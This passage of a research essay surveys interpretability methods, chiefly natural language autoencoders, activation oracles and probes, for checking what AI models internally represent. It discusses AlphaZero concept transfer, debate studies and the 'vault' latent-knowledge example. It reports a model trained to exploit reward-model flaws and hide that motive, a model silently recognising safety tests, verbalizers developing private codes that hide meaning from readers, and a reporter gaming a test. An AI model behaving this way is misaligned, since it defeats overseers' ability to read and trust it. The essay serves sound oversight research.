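An idealized judge has learned the AI's world model, but none of these experiments taught people any part of one. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues came closer in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), where they extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four chess grandmasters.

The researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity along lines of play it preferred with its activity along lines it rejected. They treated any direction in this activity that separated the two as a possible concept. They kept the concepts that seemed new to human chess and that another network could learn from examples. This part of the work did not rely on human verdicts, so human mistakes could not distort it. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a LessWrong post, connects the study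 with Collin Burns's argument that finding concepts without human labels should still work for systems that surpass people.

The grandmasters began by solving chess puzzles in which the concepts mattered. They then studied AlphaZero's own solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues reported these scores:

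| Player | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, though they did not learn every concept. Each set contained only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the fourth player's gain amounts to one more correct answer. No comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Even so, the experiment is rare evidence that experts can learn from the internal concepts of a system that surpasses them.

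The researchers had chosen concepts that were likely to be teachable, so the experiment cannot show how common harder ones are.

The players and AlphaZero also had a lot in common to begin with. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from the network, although it had never seen a human game. The overlap may be smaller in the parts of a model that matter most for its play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in deeper layers.

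The grandmasters learned something about AlphaZero's model, but they were scored on choosing its moves, not on mapping the model to human concepts. A player could learn to find the right move and still be wrong about why AlphaZero prefers it.

Another advantage of chess is that players can check their answers against AlphaZero's moves, so a player who misunderstands a concept can find out on the next puzzle. If the vault's owner misunderstands what the predictor represents, she won't find out unless the thief confesses or she finds another way to check.

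### From these judges to an ideal one

The experiments gave people different kinds of help, and they did not all measure its effect in the same way:

| What people received | Study | Compared with | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for both answers | Recchia and colleagues | Conversation with the AI alone | 69% to 73% |
| Questions to guide their research | Recchia and colleagues | Research without them | 74% to 73% |
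| A debate about COVID-19 | Rahman and colleagues | Their own first answers | 63% to 70% |
| A debate about science | Carro and colleagues | Their own first answers | 41% to 58% |
| AlphaZero's solutions | Schut and colleagues | Their own first attempts | 25% to 46% |

The last row combines the four grandmasters' puzzles. A random guess is much less likely to match a chess move than to pick the correct answer out of two, so the grandmasters' 46% is not a worse result than the 58% above it.

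These gains count against the view that nothing can improve human judgement of an AI's claims, but they do not show that more time alone would make judges reliable. Twenty minutes of research left people about as accurate as the AI they were checking, and more confident in its mistakes.

None of these experiments measured how accuracy changes as judges get more help, so we can't use them to predict how an ideal judge would do. A person who goes from 63% to 70% accuracy after one debate might level off at 72% after a hundred debates, or might eventually reach 99%. Both possibilities fit the data equally well, but idealized endorsement would be a much more practical standard if judges could reach 99%.

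More debates of this kind would not settle the matter, because an ideal judge differs from these participants in knowledge as well as in how much help she has had. The debate judges learned facts about COVID-19 or nuclear fusion, and the researchers scored their judgments against the truth. No one tested whether the judges understood what the debaters represented internally. The grandmasters studied an AI's internal concepts, but the researchers scored their moves, not their descriptions of those concepts.

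An experiment could combine the two approaches. After lessons of different lengths, grandmasters would read two descriptions of an AlphaZero concept, one faithful and one merely plausible, and say which they endorsed. If longer study made them choose the faithful description more often, the result would be direct evidence that learning an AI's world model improves endorsement. The researchers would first need to establish which description was faithful without relying on the grandmasters' opinions, perhaps by altering the concept inside AlphaZero and observing how its play changed.

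## Checking AI translations without asking whether people find them convincing

Researchers could keep idealized endorsement as the definition of a correct translation but check translations against the model, not by people's approval. They would test whether a description contains the information in the model's internal state and whether altering that state changes the model's behaviour as the description implies, so fluency would not help an unfaithful description pass.

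### From activation to text and back

When a language model reads a text, it represents each word or word fragment (token) as a long list of numbers called an activation, which changes from one layer of the network to the next. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a way to translate activations into English without human labels. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

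A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training repeats four steps:

1. The original model reads a passage, and the researchers record its activation at one token, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. They insert this activation into the verbalizer's prompt, where the representation of a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a few short descriptions of it.
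3. The reconstructor reads the descriptions, but not the passage or the activation, and outputs a list of numbers.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its list closer to the original, and rewards the verbalizer for text that led to a close match.

The score compares the reconstructor with a system that ignores the text and always guesses the average activation:

score = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of guessing the average)

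If guessing the average leaves an error of 10 and the reconstruction leaves an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This seems to avoid the human simulator. If the vault's predictor represents the diamond as stolen, a verbalizer that wrote "the diamond is safe" would make the reconstruction less accurate and lose reward, whether or not the owner would have believed it. But the loss might be small. If the theft accounts for 1% of the variation in the activation, leaving it out might lower the score only from 0.70 to 0.69.

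A high score also doesn't require readable English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at a given point in a passage. This initial training alone produced a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, they also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its initial style.

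So the explanations may sound plausible because of how the verbalizer learned to write. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that supports this. They started an autoencoder on implausible explanations, and it eventually scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard one. Judges found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version. Human approval was not part of the reward, but what a language model generates as a sensible explanation had already shaped the text.

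### True themes and invented details

Nobody has a list of everything an activation contains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests where they could anticipate some of the information, such as a user's occupation. The explanations became more informative on these tests during training, though some gains were small. On one test, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that just read the original passage would probably have done well on all five.

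They also had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compare claims in the explanations with the passages. It found a substantial rate of false claims, and that rate stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about details, and most false claims were related to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

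True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in explanations of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them usually hurt the reconstruction more. Neither sign reliably showed whether a single claim was true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends looking for themes and confirming them by other methods.

The vault's owner needs to know whether the thief succeeded, though, and the theme "This concerns the security of a valuable object" would be accurate either way.

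Other models may invent more as training continues. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that standard training made explanations more useful for predicting behaviour but added unsupported details. A modified method models the whole range of activations compatible with an explanation instead of predicting just one. It kept the gain in usefulness, and unsupported details grew more slowly.

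All these checks for false claims compare explanations with a text people can read. False claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch, and the error rate for claims about reasoning may differ from the rate for claims about the text.

### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

A more direct check is to change the internal state and see what the model does. Jack Lindsey and colleagues did this in an experiment that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* uses as its benchmark. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, found a feature that seemed to represent Texas, and replaced it with one for California. The model answered "Sacramento". We would have no reason to expect that answer if the feature had nothing to do with Texas.

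Researchers can use the reconstructor to run similar tests on explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The explanation of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, changed related words to match, and ran the reconstructor on both versions. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

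The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. But its original preference for even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the setup through the public version of the model.

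They took the result as evidence that the explanation had captured what the model believed about its reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* more cautiously suggests that the altered state affects the choice but might represent the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of output, rather than a belief. All of these could respond to the edit in the same way.

The same ambiguity matters more when the claim is about something hidden. Anthropic reports that when Claude was tested for destructive actions while coding, 16% of explanations showed signs that it recognised the test, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and less than 1% in ordinary use. Researchers made the signs less common by making the tests more realistic, and raised or lowered their frequency by altering activations associated with being tested.

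This is good evidence that something inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. It does not establish that the model believes it is being tested, because a state that represented artificial-sounding prompts would respond to the same changes. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the model a real request that sounds artificial and a test that sounds natural, and seeing which one produces the signs.

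### Passing the reconstruction test with only the gist

An explanation can get many details wrong and still make the activation easy to reconstruct. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this with a publicly available verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Its explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 means no better than a mismatched activation and 1 means perfect. Dingeto then replaced claims with false ones, one at a time, and reran the reconstructor. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference when replaced.

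This figure is a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a separate check, a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed real effects at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still low.

Dingeto's other results suggest that most of the score came from the general subject. The reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto removed the content words. Simple probes, which try to predict a fact from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, recovered specific facts about a third as well as the gist. Many of the details were probably missing from the activation, so the verbalizer could not read them.

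A different failure appeared in small artificial worlds where Dingeto knew every fact. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer used false words and the reconstructor relied on them to recover the activation. A second reconstructor that had not trained with that verbalizer made little use of the same words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing explanations, reordering them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so they found little evidence of codes. Denamganaï found some private conventions in an autoencoder for Google's Gemma but not in one for Qwen. Autoencoders therefore don't always develop codes, but a good score cannot rule them out.

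Denamganaï proved why. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and σ a rule that swaps "safe" and "stolen" wherever either word appears. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo the swap before reading. The complete process is then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The reconstructed activation and the score are exactly the same, but the vault's owner, who reads the words in their usual sense, now gets the opposite answer. The proof works for any reversible change of wording, so no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Training might still tend to produce readable and accurate text.

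To measure how much a reader could learn, Denamganaï took about 95 real conversations for each of two models. A language model wrote a true description of each conversation and eight fluent alternatives that changed one or two details, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Other AI systems tried to identify the true description. Their scores measured how much the evidence improved their rankings, from 0% (no better than with mismatched evidence) to 100% (a perfect ranking).

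An AI judge scored 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself, but only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the autoencoder's explanation instead. But when the false options described different conversations, systems using Qwen's autoencoder scored 58 to 74%. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation the model had read than which details were true.

### Whether the verbalizer reads the model or answers from memory

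An explanation can also be accurate without coming from the activation. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods in which one language model answers questions about the activations of another, the target model. A typical question was what currency is used in a country that the target model had just read about.

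One method, Latent Interpretation Tuning, trains the verbalizer on questions with known answers. It averaged 64% with Llama 3 as both target and verbalizer. An ordinary copy of Llama 3, given the original text but no activations, also averaged 64%. The other method, Patchscopes, requires no training and averaged 38%. These tests could not show whether either method revealed anything about the target beyond the text the target was given.

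In a better test, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and trained the target model on their biographies. Someone who could read the target's knowledge would be able to name an invented person's favourite food. The researchers then varied which of the two models had learned the facts:

| Target had learned the facts | Verbalizer had learned the facts | Average accuracy with Latent Interpretation Tuning |
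|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 24% |
| No | Yes | 27% |

In the last two tests, each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing explains part of those scores. But the verbalizer did no worse when the target lacked the facts, so it was apparently using the name to look them up in its own memory. A simple probe trained on the target's activations averaged only about 25%, so the facts may have been hard to extract by any method. Li and colleagues tested both methods on models with 8 billion parameters and no larger ones.

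Their result matters for one of the most impressive uses of natural language autoencoders. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal this motive. An AI auditor tried to discover why the model did odd things, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% without one.

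But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the verbalizer from the deceptive model, so its parameters already contained some information about the secret. It could have identified the situation from the activation and filled in the motive from its parameters. The motive would still be useful to an auditor, but the success doesn't prove that the activation contained it. The researchers could test this by repeating the audit with a verbalizer built from a version of the model that had never learned the secret.

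### Models with planted knowledge

Experiments like these depend on researchers knowing what a model has learned. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* uses models trained to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appears in a question and to answer normally otherwise. Across 12 sets of questions, simple probes could often recover the right answer from a model's middle layers even when the model gave the wrong one. The probes also worked on harder questions than the ones they were trained on.

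This is encouraging because Bob plays much the same role as the vault's owner, and the probes found the true answer when it differed from Bob's. The researchers also tried to detect untruthful answers by looking for unusual internal activity. Given one truthful and one untruthful answer, their method would rate the untruthful one as more unusual 94% of the time.

However, the planted mistakes may have been unusually easy to see through. The researchers added them by lightly retraining a finished model, which could have left its original knowledge intact. A model that learned to mislead people over a long period of training might store its knowledge differently.

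In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the party game Taboo, and then tried to recover the word from inside the model. Success is easy to score because there is only one right answer, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds convincing.

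Known answers can also serve as training data. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Its training includes questions about hidden instructions given to the other model, so researchers can grade its answers without interpreting the activations. Latent Interpretation Tuning is an early method of this type.

A direct question is convenient, but its wording hints at a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the question could raise or lower their oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a response concerning electronic locks, it produced a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. In Denamganaï's test with closely matched descriptions, an AI judge scored 19% when reading an oracle's answers, not much better than when reading the autoencoder's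 explanations. But Denamganaï asked the oracle only one general question, and a more specific one might have produced a more useful answer.

Denamganaï also tested whether the autoencoder's explanations revealed a fact that was not in the text. Models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then answered them again without it. Comparing the two runs showed whether the hint had caused their answers, so nobody's opinion about the models' reasoning could have biased the test. A probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and AI judges recovered little information about its influence from them. A defender of idealized endorsement can cite this as a test of faithfulness that did not require an ideal judge.

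Passing 300 independent tests of this kind without a mistake would be good evidence that a method's failure rate is below 1%, but only for cases like the ones tested. A method that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. The planted facts are words, names, hints and answers that people already understand. The tests don't cover a predictor that models the vault in unfamiliar concepts, because nobody can plant a fact in concepts they don't have.

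### Making almost any answers come out true

Logic gives us a reason to doubt that reading the predictor is enough, even if the translator never simulates a person. A sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words stand for. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. The predictor's network contains a huge number of things that the owner's words could stand for, so training could find an interpretation that makes her answers "true" but matches "diamond" with something other than diamonds.

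Suppose she has answered 20 yes-or-no questions, each about a different video, and the predictor has a million features that are each either on or off. If the features behaved like independent coin tosses, about one would match all 20 answers by luck:

1,000,000 / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.95

There are also about 500 billion pairs of features. About 477,000 of them would match under the rule "the answer is yes if exactly one of the two is on".

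Another 80 answers would almost certainly eliminate all of these. But a more flexible translator could use rules that combine any number of features, and a vast number of those rules would match all 100 answers. Some would match even if the owner had mislabelled every theft. Real features don't behave like coin tosses, but the example shows that making someone's answers come out true may be very weak evidence that a translation is correct.

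A penalty for complicated translations would remove many of these accidental matches, but, as in the Game of Life, it might also remove the right one. Developers could also reject a reporter that works equally well with many different predictors, because its answers cannot depend much on the details of any of them. The Alignment Research Center found that a bad reporter could get around this test by checking whether it was attached to the expected predictor and failing with any other. Two entrants in its contest suggested also penalising reporters that someone could easily adapt to other predictors, but a reporter could avoid that penalty if its workings were obscure enough to make adaptation difficult.

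A more promising approach is to require the translation to respect how the predictor works. In 2024, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for treating an internal state of a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. For a state that supposedly represents the diamond's location, they would mean roughly the following:

- **Accuracy:** the state gives the right location in cases where the predictor should know it.
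- **Coherence:** the probabilities it gives to "the diamond is here" and "the diamond is not here" add up to about 1.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works across different subjects, such as coins in a drawer as well as diamonds in a vault.
- **Use:** the predictor relies on the state, so altering it changes the output in appropriate ways.

A translation that matched "diamond" to an arbitrary combination of features would probably fail the last two checks. There would be no reason to expect it to work for coins, and altering those features would scramble the predicted video instead of removing the diamond from it.

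The standards do less to exclude a human simulator. The vault's AI might have an internal estimate of what a person watching the video will believe. That estimate could be accurate in easy cases, coherent and uniform, and the AI could use it to choose plans that earn high ratings. To distinguish it from the AI's internal state for the diamond's location, researchers would need to test what the AI uses each one for. Altering the state for the diamond's location should change the footage the AI predicts of a jeweller lifting the stone next week. Altering the estimate of the viewer's belief should change the rating it predicts for today's video.

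David Chalmers argued in 2025 that interpretability research should aim to find attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cool. Finding a concept is only part of this, because a feature for "theft" could be active when the predictor expects a theft, has ruled one out or is processing the owner's question about thieves. Chalmers proposed the goal of "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of all of a system's relevant attitudes. He also compared existing tools with philosophical theories of what gives mental states their content.

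Such a record would be close to what the owner wants from a reporter. But to check that it was right, someone would first need a theory of which internal states count as beliefs and what makes them beliefs about diamonds. The map between world models raises the same problem, because Christiano defined what the map should do without explaining how to find it.

### Judgements people still have to make

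Evidence from the model reduces the role of human judgement but does not eliminate it. Someone still has to choose which states to alter, decide what a description predicts, and check whether the prediction came true. In the couplet experiment, the last step meant checking whether the line ended in "mouse" instead of "rabbit". A person can do this reliably without judging whether the explanation is convincing.

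*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recommends separating the part of an explanation that identifies a state from the part that describes what the state does. The reconstruction score would support only the identification. Researchers would mark the description as a hypothesis until they had tested it with an intervention, and they would require more testing when the consequences of a mistake were more serious. The test must also be one that the verbalizer could not have adapted to during training.

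Dingeto's experiments show why that last condition matters. When Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for making claims that affected the reconstruction, the reward rose because the verbalizer rearranged its sentences. A separate audit found no improvement in the claims. In another experiment, an adversary replaced true words in explanations with false ones, choosing the replacements that lowered the score least. This removed about 87% of the score penalty for using false words. A model can thus learn to satisfy a reconstruction score without making its explanations more accurate, much as it can learn to satisfy a human evaluator.

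As a remedy, Dingeto trained the model under study so that simple probes could read selected facts from its activations. On a small language model, a probe then ranked a randomly chosen true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. Against the adversary, the figures were 95% with the training and 51% without it. However, developers have to choose the facts in advance, and the probe shows only that the model stores them. Altering the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so its behaviour may have depended on other information.

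For narrow questions about familiar things, these methods can make the idealized standard more usable. The owner and her engineers can agree on what should follow if the diamond is gone, then test whether the predictor's state has those consequences. They might still overlook a second state that would pass the same tests, but if they fix the tests in advance, a fluent explanation won't make that mistake more likely. But if the predictor's concepts match nothing they recognise, they can't choose tests until they have learned some of its world model.
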